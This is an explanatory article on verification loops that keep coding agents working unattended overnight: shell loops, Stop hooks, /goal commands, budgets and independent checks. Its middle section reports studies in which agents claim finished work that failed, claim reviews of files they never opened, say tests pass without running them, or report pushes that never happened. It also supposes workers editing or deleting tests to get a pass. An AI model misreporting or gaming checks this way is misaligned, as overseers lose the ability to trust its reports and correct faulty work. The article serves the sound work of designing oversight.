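# Verification loops for autonomous agents: tests, reviewers and supervision on long unattended runs

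## What a verification loop is and how it came into use

In a verification loop, software repeatedly sends an AI agent back to work until the result passes a check or the run reaches a limit. Programmers began sharing simple versions in 2025 for jobs too long for one sitting, such as moving a code base to a new library, cleaning up years of untidy code, or hunting a fault that shows up one time in fifty. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered verification loops as a built-in command in their coding tools. With a loop, nobody has to sit at the keyboard typing "keep going". But nobody reads or approves the individual steps of an unattended run either, so a mistake that the check misses goes into the finished work.

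### The parts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands and edit files, and chooses its next step based on the results. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It executes the model's commands, keeps a transcript of everything the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received, and controls whether the agent gets another turn. A turn starts when the model receives an instruction and ends when it returns control, and may contain dozens of commands.

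A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, assumed a context window of about 170,000 tokens and found that results got worse the more of them he used. Addy Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, points out that even a window of a million tokens fills up, and that performance drops well before it is full. A job that lasts all night therefore won't fit in the agent's context window, so the plan, the notes and the list of finished items have to be kept in files on disk.

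The worker is the agent that does the task. A check is anything outside the worker's own judgement that returns a verdict on the work, such as a test suite, a build, a script or a second agent. The budget is the declared limit on attempts, time, tokens or money. The stop condition is the stated rule for ending the loop, whether the worker has succeeded, failed or used up the budget.

### One pass through the loop

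Suppose a company's payment service charges cards through an outside library that has a new version. The service calls the library in 200 places, called call sites. In the new version, the main function has a different name and needs one more argument, and when a bank declines a card, it raises an error instead of returning a code. At ten in the evening, the engineer who owns the service tells an agent to update all 200 call sites and keep working until the test suite passes. The suite takes ten minutes to run, and the engineer will be back at seven in the morning.

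The job is a typical one: the first use that Anthropic lists for its looping command is migrating a module until every call site compiles and the tests pass. A single pass goes roughly like this:

1. The worker searches the code for call sites that still use the old version, picks a few and edits them.
2. The test suite runs against the edited code.
3. The results come back as text. Two tests have failed, say, and the output gives the file, the line, the value the test expected and the value it got.
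4. If anything has failed, the worker reads that output and edits again. If call sites remain, it moves on to the next few. If all is done and the suite passes, the loop ends in success, and if seven o'clock or the token limit comes first, it ends without success.

The third step matters because a bare "no" would leave the worker guessing, whereas a failing line with two values on it usually narrows the search to a few lines of code. Huntley calls this back pressure, a term he applies to anything that can reject bad code, including compilers, type checkers and security scanners. He also insists that the check be fast. In the invented example, the nine-hour night allows at most 54 runs of a ten-minute suite, even if the worker spent no time editing. The worker must then change about four call sites between full runs, which makes each failure harder to trace. Huntley's remedy is to have the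 agent run only the tests for the code it has just changed. This is quicker, but damage elsewhere in the program goes undiscovered until the full suite runs.

Who runs the check varies. In Huntley's set-up, the worker runs the tests because its instructions require it to. In the scripted version that Osmani describes, the script calls the worker, runs the tests itself, appends the outcome to a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and only then picks the next task. The worker therefore cannot skip the tests or misreport their results.

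### Loops that run on a timer

All of this moves forward only when the worker finishes a turn. A different arrangement goes by the clock: a supervising agent wakes every half hour, for instance, looks at what other agents have been doing, and starts, redirects or stops them. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) draws the line between two commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool: `/goal` keeps an agent going until a condition holds, and `/loop` runs a job at a set interval. (Scheduled agents do other work too, such as sorting the night's error reports, but supervision is the use that matters for long runs.)

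A check that runs on a timer can catch problems that a check at the end of a turn misses. A worker waiting on a hung command never reaches the end of its turn, and a worker that has spent two hours on a single call site may be producing sound test results the whole time. Anthropic's goal command includes a timer for a related reason. The command skips its usual evaluation while a background process is running, so after 30 minutes of waiting, the harness prompts the worker to look at what is running and fix or stop anything stuck.

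### From a shell script to a product command

Huntley showed his technique to about 15 people at a meetup on 19 June 2025 and published it in July, according to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, a first-hand account from the software company HumanLayer. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, the hapless schoolboy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form it is one line of shell script:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

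The line passes a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats indefinitely. (The July 2025 version called Amp, a rival agent from Sourcegraph.) Each pass begins with an empty context window. The agent reads the specification and a to-do list from disk, picks the most important item, works only on that, and saves the result if the tests pass. Huntley concedes that rereading the same documents every time is wasteful, but thinks the near-empty window justifies it. Because a new agent has no record of why an earlier one wrote a test, Huntley has the agent write the reason beside each test, which helps later agents decide whether to keep, change or delete the test.

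Huntley's famous line has no stop condition. Tests could block bad code within a pass, but the loop ran until he ended it. While it was building a programming language called Cursed, he watched the output for bad patterns and rewrote the instructions to correct them. He still sometimes woke to code that did not compile. It took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes. Tests written from that specification would probably have contained the same contradiction.

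In December 2025 Anthropic released the technique as a plugin for Claude Code. According to the company's *Ralph Loop* page, when the agent tries to end the session, the plugin feeds it the same prompt again, until the agent prints an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or reaches a maximum number of passes. This added the missing stop condition, although the agent can print the phrase without having finished the work. Dex objected that the plugin missed the point of Ralph, which to him was to split the work into small pieces, each with its own context window, rather than to run forever.

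OpenAI followed on 30 April 2026 with a `/goal` command in version 0.128.0 of Codex, its coding agent. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Simon Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, because Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up a set token budget. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* contrasts this with an ordinary prompt, after which the agent works, reports and waits. The feature was experimental until OpenAI made it generally available on 21 May, according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). By then Anthropic had released a command of the same name in version 2.1.139 of Claude Code (Anthropic, *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, 2026). In Claude Code, a model separate from the one doing the work decides after each turn whether the condition holds. Both commands share the Ralph loop's persistence, but they continue an existing conversation,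 whereas Huntley's script discards the conversation after every pass.

The name for the whole practice, "loop engineering", came last. In *Loop Engineering*, an essay of 7 June, Osmani (2026) described it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. He quoted two well-known developers to that effect, Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent OpenClaw, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had said "My job is to write loops". According to Andrew Ng's letter *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, viral mentions by the same two men made the name a buzzphrase. Osmani warns that when a loop runs unattended, nobody is watching when it makes mistakes, and he also worries about token costs.

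### How long the runs last

In August 2025, Dex left a Ralph loop running to bring a company's web code into line with a written standard. He checked after six hours, found that the agent had reported that the work was finished, and stopped it. His colleagues mostly liked the result but never merged it, because it soon conflicted with other changes to the code. He has since preferred one small change a night.

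The longer figures are companies' statements about their own products or work. OpenAI promised in its announcement of the general release that Codex would keep working towards a goal "even across hours or days". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* relays Anthropic's claim of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests of a Claude Sonnet model in autumn 2025, including one run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the marketing agency Monks, gave a figure of 36 to 48 hours in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, and said the agents were "not making mistakes". Digiday reports no outside test of that claim. Ter Haar said the agents tested their code against the requirements and reviewed one another's work, so his claim depends on how good those checks were and on what his staff looked at afterwards.

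How long an agent runs is a poor measure of what it can do, since it can spend all night failing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR cautions that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. Few of its tasks are long. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but still had only 31. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even if the figure is accurate, a 16-hour horizon means that a model fails half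 of the tasks of that length, so anyone who delegates one overnight needs a way to check whether the agent succeeded.

### What the owner knows in the morning

At 7:00, the owner of the payment service finds that the loop ended at 4:40 and that the test suite passes. She now has to work out what she can conclude from that.

She knows only that one command succeeded on the files as they were at that minute. This doesn't establish that the service works with the new library, which is what she wants to conclude. The suite may exercise only 140 of the 200 call sites, and the other 60 could contain almost any code that compiles. The worker could also edit the test files, so the tests that passed may not be the ones she left at ten. There may also be no test for a declined card. In that case, a call site that still checks for the old return code will crash the first time a card is declined, and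 one where the worker suppressed the new error to get past a failure could let goods ship that nobody has paid for.

All of these outcomes produce the same green result on her screen. The worker has also left a summary reporting that the migration is complete.

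## Why the agent's own report is not enough

The owner of the payment service starts her morning by reading the worker's summary, and only the worker was present for the overnight run. In 2026 several research groups compared what coding agents reported with what a hidden test or the transcript showed. Their figures give a rough idea of how much weight she should give the summary.

### How far a report of completion shifts the odds

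*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark from the company Klavis AI, is the closest match to an overnight job. It has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps on one code base. In one step, the agent might have to move an interpreter from one version of the Lua language to the next, or a web application to a newer release of its framework. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left at the end of the previous one, including any mistakes. When it stops, the benchmark runs tests built from the same specification as the instructions, most of which are hidden from the agent. The agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

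Nine models attempted each of the 69 tasks four times. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of attempts. Grok 4.7 came last with 1.4%, and 38 tasks were never solved by any model. On the 13 migration tasks, which most resemble the payment service, the nine models together succeeded in 13.9% of attempts. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that gap must reflect the difficulty of particular tasks, but an agent that moves on from a broken step also has to build on it.

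Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the limit. To see why the others had stopped, Zeng and colleagues sampled 2,157 passed and failed steps and used a model to classify the agent's final messages. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It cited the time limit in 3% and gave no final report in 19%.

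The 52% doesn't settle how much a clean report is worth, because agents write clean reports about good work too. They did so in 73% of the passed steps. A clean report was therefore 73/52, or about 1.4, times as likely after a pass as after a failure. Over all steps, 35% passed and 65% failed, so the odds of a pass change as follows:

(35/65) × (73/52) ≈ 0.54 × 1.40 ≈ 0.76

Odds of 0.76 to 1 are a probability of 43%, so more than half of the steps that the agent reported complete, with no problems mentioned, had failed. Someone who knew only the overall pass rate would give a step a 35% chance of having passed, and should raise that estimate by 8 percentage points after reading such a report.

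An owner learns more when the agent admits a problem or leaves no summary than when it reports that everything went well. A clean report was missing from 27% of passed steps and 48% of failed ones, so its absence lowers the chance of a pass from 35% to about 23%.

A clean report is better evidence of success from some models than from others. Opus 5.5's steps failed 43% of the time overall but 26% of the time when it gave a clean report, so the odds of a pass were roughly twice as high after a clean report. Grok 4.7's steps failed 86% of the time overall and 82% of the time after a clean report. Reports from the better models are therefore worth reading, but even Opus 5.5's are not enough on their own.

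Opus 5.5, one of the nine models under test, sorted the messages. It was not shown which model had written a message or whether the step had passed, and a second round of labelling on 209 of the steps gave the same answer 94.5% of the time. The optimisation tasks, about a fifth of all steps, are a bigger concern. In these tasks the agent had to speed up code by more than the benchmark's own solution did, and 88.2% of the failed steps produced correct code that was too slow. Some of the clean reports on failed steps must therefore describe correct code that missed the speed threshold, which is a milder fault than reporting broken code as finished.

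### Reports compared with the record

A report can also be wrong about what the agent did, even when the result is good. Researchers test for this by comparing the report with the transcript.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. The prompt asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers then used the transcripts to check which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed to have covered everything, in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in only about one in five did it disclose that the review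 was incomplete.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Similarly, an owner who reads "I checked all 200 call sites" may be left with undetected defects if the worker opened only some of them.

Reports from ordinary work are better, but many still contain false or unsupported claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to log publicly, with the transcript up to the point of each report. It found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%). An unsupported claim may still be true. Developers who publish their sessions may also not be typical, so the rate may not hold for coding agents in general.

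The same researchers looked separately at 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done something real. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the proposed change the user was waiting for was not updated.

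Those 339 claims came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The study kept 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the state of its own work. That figure is a share of objections, not sessions, and it excludes false reports that developers missed or worked around without objecting. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of objections fell. But the growth is not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line tools alone, so a shift from one type of tool to the other may explain some of it.

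In the same study, the conversation showed the problem being resolved in 1,504 episodes of all kinds. The agent corrected the problem on its own in 2.99% of these and after the developer objected in 91.49%. This finding matters more for unattended runs, because no developer is there overnight to object.

The lowest count comes from *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. It compared the builders' final reports with their own records. In 9 of 61 reports (about 15%), the builder claimed the work was complete but the records contradicted it. Six of these were among the 42 reports on new agents, and three were among the 19 on improvements to existing ones. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. This fits the pattern in Multi-step SWE, where an admission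 of failure was more informative than a claim of success.

The rates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted only claims of completion that the record contradicts, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work. Smyth and colleagues' highest figure, 80.4%, is for incomplete runs only. About 55% of all their runs ended in a misleading report. None of these numbers is a general rate of misreporting by agents, and the owner of the payment service can't take any of them as her own risk.

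### Mistakes, and reports that the record contradicts

Many wrong reports are consistent with everything in the transcript. In these cases, the worker has misunderstood the task, written tests based on the same misunderstanding, and correctly reported that the tests pass. In one Multi-step SWE run, a Qwen model building a mail server reversed the order of two arguments in a command. The standard that defined the right order was in its workspace, but the model changed the code to match a test it had written. In another run, a Claude model's page-layout program passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The suite had 2 public tests and 22 hidden tests of floating layout.

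The payment service could fail in the same way. Suppose the worker wrongly assumes that the new library returns a code when a bank declines a card, as the old one did. It may then write a stand-in for the library that returns that code. Its tests will pass, and its report that "all tests pass" will be true. The owner would not find the fault by checking the transcript for false statements, because there are none. The owner needs a test from a person or system that did not share the worker's reading of the manual.

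In other runs the agent saw evidence of a defect and dismissed it. A DeepSeek model saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. It accepted the value because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. A Claude model moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14 accepted 11 methods that its type checker had flagged. These are errors of judgement that an engineer might well have made. They are also errors of reporting if the final message leaves out the evidence, because the owner then doesn't learn about the agent's decision and can't disagree with it.

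Sometimes an agent reports a real result that came from an earlier version of the code. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy", when the health check had succeeded on the previous version and the new one had not yet started. A worker makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it runs the test suite, tidies three more call sites and then reports that the suite passes. The harness can rule this out by running the suite itself after the last edit.

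Some agents deliver programs that look finished but fail when run. In *AgentSWE*, 58.1% of 270 test runs of newly built agents failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code did little to identify the failures. A model that only read the code gave an average score of 44.2 to programs that later scored zero and 45.8 to the rest. These averages exclude the weakest builder, which did worst on both measures.

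Early stopping is harder to explain. A common suspicion is that agents wrap up as their context window fills. Osmani's observation that performance drops well before the window is full makes this plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. Smyth and colleagues made sure that all the files in a review would fit into each model's window, so a lack of room cannot explain why agents skipped files, though an earlier decline in performance could. In Multi-step SWE, sessions that passed and failed on the same step lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an owner can't tell from a session's length whether the agent gave up too soon.

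An agent that names a failing test and stops has left the job unfinished, but it has reported the failure. A report looks most like misreporting when the agent describes an action it never took. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such claims with session logs. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after only reading files and searching the text of the tests, without running them. Another said it had pushed its changes, though the log contains no push. Misreading the specification can't explain these claims, because each agent's own transcript contained the information it needed to report correctly.

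Even so, a false statement is not proof of an intention to deceive. The transcript shows that the claim and the actions disagree. It doesn't show whether the model lost track of what it had done, reported its plan as if it had carried it out, or produced the sentence because training had rewarded sentences like it. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining overclaiming without reference to intent. Tang and colleagues tried to assign causes and could not determine one in 48.17% of the episodes that involved misreporting. They suggest that training may reward working code and finished-sounding answers more than honest reports, which are harder to score, but they offer this as one possible explanation and did not test it. (Agents that deliberately obtain a pass without doing the task are a separate problem, with separate evidence.)

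The owner can choose the right remedy without knowing whether a false report was intentional. She can catch a made-up test run by comparing the report with the transcript, but that comparison won't show that the agent misread a manual, so for that she needs a check the agent didn't write.

### When self-checking helps

Doubts about models judging their own work are older than coding agents. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models did poorly at correcting their reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking a model to look again sometimes made its answers worse. A model that misunderstood a problem has no new information when it only rereads its own answer. Yang and colleagues mention two methods from the same period that add information. CRITIC has a model use external tools to criticise and revise its output, and Reflexion has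 it keep written lessons from the feedback on one attempt for use in the next.

Outside feedback has since become routine. A coding agent can compile its program, run it and read the errors dozens of times in an hour, so the 2023 result does not carry over directly to an agent with a test suite. Tang and colleagues found that agents corrected themselves unusually often after malformed commands and wrong file paths, which the command line exposes at once. But a misread requirement produces no error message, so the agent has to look for evidence against its own reading, and it also decides where to look.

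The successful runs in Multi-step SWE show that some agents check their work against a suitable reference. In a task to build software for encrypted connections, an Opus 5.5 run that passed found an established conformance suite in the local package registry, built it and fixed the bugs it exposed. A Gemini 4 Argon run that failed had tested its work only against one existing program. In a migration task, two agents upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared the new behaviour with the original application's, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other made no such comparison and failed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that passing runs differed from failing ones mainly in what the agents checked their work against. But they chose these cases after seeing the results, so the passing runs may simply have been better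 at both the work and the checking.

Wang and colleagues told an agent to invent its own test cases, run its program on them from beginning to end, and repair what failed. With this instruction, the average score on hidden test cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 out of 100 when the agent built a translator for scientific papers, which is within the variation between runs. When it built a slide generator, the average barely changed, from 29.6 to 31.2, but the standard deviation fell from 12.6 to 4.5. With only three builds in each condition, these results are weak evidence that self-testing makes very bad results rarer. They do not show that it makes the finished program reliable.

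More feedback doesn't necessarily make an agent's report more accurate. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models household jobs in a simulated home, such as switching on a lamp, and required each model to end with a report on the state of the job. Two models reached the right state in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. The first both did the job and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but the second in only 17.4%, often because it carried on past the goal and never reported at all. With added feedback on their actions, the models generally completed more jobs, but only some of them reported better. These models worked from camera images and had no tests to run, so the numbers don't transfer to programming, but they do show that a model can improve at a task without getting better at recognising when it has finished.

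For the payment service, the most useful self-check would not depend on how the worker read the manual. The worker could run the old and new versions on the same recorded payments, including declined cards, and compare which orders each version releases for shipping. If the worker saves that comparison as a script, the harness can rerun it after the last edit, and the owner can read the result without relying on the worker's account.

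## Setting the stop condition and the budget

The overnight run needs a stop condition as well as a script that compares the old and new payment services. Before ten o'clock, the owner has to decide who or what checks whether the work is done, what information is available for that check, what happens when the work fails it, and what ends the run if the work never passes. Four common designs differ on these points.

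| Design | Who decides that the work is done | What the decision rests on | What ends the run anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell loop | The owner's script | The exit code of the check | A counter or clock that the owner adds |
| Stop script in Claude Code | The owner's script | Whatever the script runs or reads | Eight refusals in a row without a tool call |
| `/goal` in Claude Code | A small separate model | The conversation | Some errors, several idle turns, or a limit written into the condition |
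| Goals in Codex | The working model | Files, command output and the conversation | A token budget, if the owner sets one |

### The shell loop

Huntley's one-line script runs until somebody kills it, but a stop condition takes only a few more lines. Osmani reckons that a bash script and a JSON file (a structured text file) are enough to build a working long-running agent in an evening. For the payment service, the script could look like this, where `run-agent` stands for whichever command starts the agent:

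```
for pass in $(seq 1 40); do
  run-agent < PROMPT.md
  ./check.sh > last-result.txt 2>&1 && exit 0
done
exit 1
```

Each pass ends with the check. An exit code of 0 means success, and any other code means failure. The loop stops the first time the check succeeds. If the check fails, the script saves its output to a file that the next agent is instructed to read. The script stops after 40 failed passes.

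This loop's main strength is that nothing the worker writes about its own progress can end it. But the counter advances only when the agent returns, so a command that hangs can hold up the loop all night unless the owner adds a time limit. The exit code also doesn't show whether the code is bad or the check is broken. If the test database goes down, the loop will use its remaining passes to have agents repair code that may be fine. And if the new library lacks a function that the service needs, the worker can't end the run by reporting the problem.

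### A script that runs when the agent tries to stop

Claude Code can run the owner's scripts, which Anthropic calls hooks, at fixed points in a session. A Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the script receives the agent's last message, the location of the transcript, a list of background tasks and a flag that shows whether a Stop hook has already sent the agent back to work. The script can run any test the owner likes. If it ends with exit code 2, or returns a "block" decision with a reason, the agent continues and receives the error message or reason as its next instruction. Unlike the shell loop, this continues the same conversation, so the agent can still see what it has tried.

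Test programs usually exit with code 1 when a test fails. Claude Code treats that code as a fault in the hook, shows a notice and lets the agent stop. If an owner installs the bare test command as her Stop hook, the loop will therefore end at the first failure. She needs a wrapper that turns a failed test into exit code 2. She also needs to raise the time limit, because command hooks get ten minutes by default and the payment service's test suite takes all ten.

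Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks eight attempts to stop in a row, but each tool call resets the count. An agent that keeps editing the same file between attempts can therefore run all night without reaching the cap. Anthropic's guide to hooks also recommends that the script exit early if the flag shows that it has already sent the agent back. A script that follows this advice blocks the first attempt to stop and accepts the next, even if the tests still fail. For an overnight job, it would be better for the script to count its refusals in a file and let the agent stop once the count reaches a limit the owner has chosen.

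A Stop hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or an error from the model's servers ends the turn, so the run can end with the code unchecked. When a fixed script can't do the check, Claude Code can send the hook's input to a model for a single judgement, or start a second agent that reads files and runs commands. Anthropic still labels the second option experimental, and its default limit of 60 seconds is far too short to run the payment service's tests.

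### `/goal`, where a small model reads the conversation

`/goal` in Claude Code saves the owner from writing a hook. She types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which also serves as the worker's first instruction. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the worker starts another turn with the reason as guidance. If it is "met" or "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed, respectively.

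The small model cannot open a file or run a command, so Anthropic advises writing conditions that the worker's own output can demonstrate, such as "`npm test` exits 0". *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) says more bluntly that the evaluator only checks the transcript against the hard rules in the condition and does not judge whether the work is good.

For the payment service, this arrangement could catch a worker that reports running the tests when it didn't, because the conversation would contain no test output. It would probably miss that a test run came before the last three edits, unless the condition requires a fresh run and the evaluator detects the order. It would certainly miss the 60 untested call sites if they never come up in the conversation. Anthropic's documentation gives no figure for how often the small model accepts unfinished work.

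The "impossible" verdict ends a run when the task can't be done, a case that neither the shell loop nor a simple Stop hook handles. Suppose the new library has dropped a type of refund that the service depends on. A worker that can neither succeed nor stop will repeat itself or start changing the task, perhaps by deleting the refund tests. With `/goal`, it can present its evidence and the small model can end the run. But the small model relies on the worker's account of the obstacle, so a worker that misreads the manual may persuade it to end a run that could have succeeded. That would waste a night's run, though a mistaken "met" would be worse because it could put a faulty payment service into use.

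Anthropic suggests limiting a run with a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The worker reports its progress against that clause, and the small model judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. No counter cuts the run off. If the owner resumes an interrupted session, Claude Code restores the condition but resets the displayed turn count, timer and token usage, so the new figures don't cover the whole job.

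A run can also stop for reasons unrelated to the code. Claude Code clears the goal if the credit balance runs out, the login fails, the model becomes unavailable, or the conversation overflows its context window and can't be recovered. If the connection drops or the server is overloaded, it retries three times and then pauses the goal. It also pauses the goal when it hits a rate limit or goes several consecutive turns without a tool call. Unless the session can resume automatically when a usage limit resets, work on the payment service may stop at one in the morning and not resume until the owner wakes up.

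### Codex Goals, where the worker audits itself

In Codex, the model that did the work may also mark the goal complete. OpenAI requires it to audit the result first by comparing the objective with the changed files, test results and other evidence. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, Vaughan's guide to the first release, lists the steps in Codex's built-in instructions. The model turns the objective into concrete deliverables, makes a checklist pairing each requirement with evidence, inspects the actual files and outputs, and confirms that the checklist covers everything. The instructions forbid the model to treat passing tests as proof that it has met requirements the tests don't cover.

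Unlike Claude Code's small evaluator, this auditor can open the code and search for old calls. A proper audit could find the 60 untested call sites. But a worker that has misread the manual will repeat the mistake in its checklist. The audit also depends on the worker following its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", but the benchmarks in the previous section contain many confident reports on failed work.

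Codex limits how the worker can change its goal. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language study of the source code, found that the model can change a goal's status only to "complete" or "blocked". The user or the system controls pausing, resuming and clearing. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex pauses and notifies the user when it meets a blocker. The "blocked" status gives the worker a legitimate way to report failure, but the worker also decides when to stop, a decision that Claude Code gives to a separate model.

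Between turns, Codex continues only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending and the user has not typed anything. If a continuation turn contains no tool call, Codex suppresses the next one to prevent the agent from generating text all night without acting. Vaughan also reports that in the first release, Codex did no work on a goal in Plan Mode, where the agent plans before it edits, but still showed the goal as active and kept its clock running.

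The token budget is optional. When the worker reaches the budget, Codex tells it to start no substantial new work, summarise its progress, list blockers and name a useful next step. The current turn finishes normally, which lowers the risk of half-applied edits but can take token use past the limit. OpenAI stresses that reaching the budget does not count as completing the goal.

Setting the budget is mostly guesswork. Vaughan suggests 500,000 to 2 million tokens or more for changes to over 100 files, but gives no measurements. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes a run that built a design tool in about 25 hours and used about 13 million tokens. At that rate, a nine-hour overnight run would use about 4.7 million. Building a new program differs from a migration, though, so the owner would learn more from timing a batch of ten call sites in the afternoon.

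The loop in DeepSeek's open-source harness has neither an outside judge nor a required audit. It sends in one fresh worker after another until a worker declares the objective complete or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek documents this as "worker self-declaration" and has put off adding an independent evaluator and limits on tokens or time.

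### Files that carry the job from one session to the next

A stop condition covering 200 call sites is of little use if the agent loses track of which ones it has moved. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's agents tended to fail in one of two ways. They attempted the whole project at once and ran out of context halfway, or they started a later session, saw that much of the work existed and declared the project finished.

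Anthropic addressed this by splitting the job between two agents. An initializer agent runs once and writes a start-up script, a progress log called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of features. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) reports that the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing at the start. Each later session resembles a pass of Huntley's loop. A coding agent reads the log and the saved history of changes, works on a single unfinished feature and updates the log.

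The feature list gives each new session a fixed definition of the whole job. According to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a coding agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, so it can't shorten the job by deleting a hard item. Anthropic stored the list as JSON because models were less likely to improperly overwrite JSON than Markdown. But the agent still sets that field, so a "pass" is self-reported unless the harness runs the test and records the result.

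The OpenAI developer who ran Codex for 25 hours used four files. The first contained the specification and a "done when" section, the second divided the work into milestones with commands to validate each, the third contained instructions for how the agent should proceed, and the fourth was a record of its progress and decisions. If a validation failed, the agent had to fix the problem before moving on. The developer called the result "not perfect or production-ready", and the article reports no run without the files, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

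The payment service needs less than this because a search for the old function can list the 200 call sites before the run starts, and the harness can repeat the search after every pass. The log is still useful for information a search can't find, such as why the worker skipped a call site or which fix it has already tried.

Files also help within a single session. When a conversation nears the context window's limit, Codex may compact it into a summary that omits details that seem less relevant, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. Vaughan relays a bug report in which mid-turn compaction removed the goal instructions and the audit rules. The worker could then continue with only its immediate task, take passing tests as proof of completion and close the goal too early. Someone had proposed reattaching the instructions after compaction, which would add 500 to 1,000 tokens. The report concerns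 an early version, but the risk applies to any loop that keeps its rules only in the conversation. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping the full condition in a file and having the harness quote it at the start of every turn.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, so the company added context resets to the harness. It cites the resets as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can become outdated as models improve.

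### Proving that the loop will end

Bhardwaj and colleagues model these arrangements mathematically as a bounded loop with a worker, an independent gate (their word for the check) and a declared budget. A gate is independent only if it is a separate object from the worker, its input excludes the worker's transcript, and its code is stored where the worker cannot write. By this definition, the evaluator behind `/goal` is not independent, because it reads the transcript. The self-audit in Codex is not independent either, because the worker and the judge are the same model. A Stop hook or a shell script can qualify only if the worker cannot edit it.

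The gate returns one of three verdicts. PASS means the work meets the condition, REJECT means it doesn't, and INCAPACITY means the gate couldn't evaluate it. The loop runs the worker, then the gate, and ends in DONE at the first PASS. After a REJECT, the worker tries again if any budget remains; otherwise the loop ends in HALT. INCAPACITY ends the loop immediately in ERROR, because rerunning the worker can't fix a broken gate.

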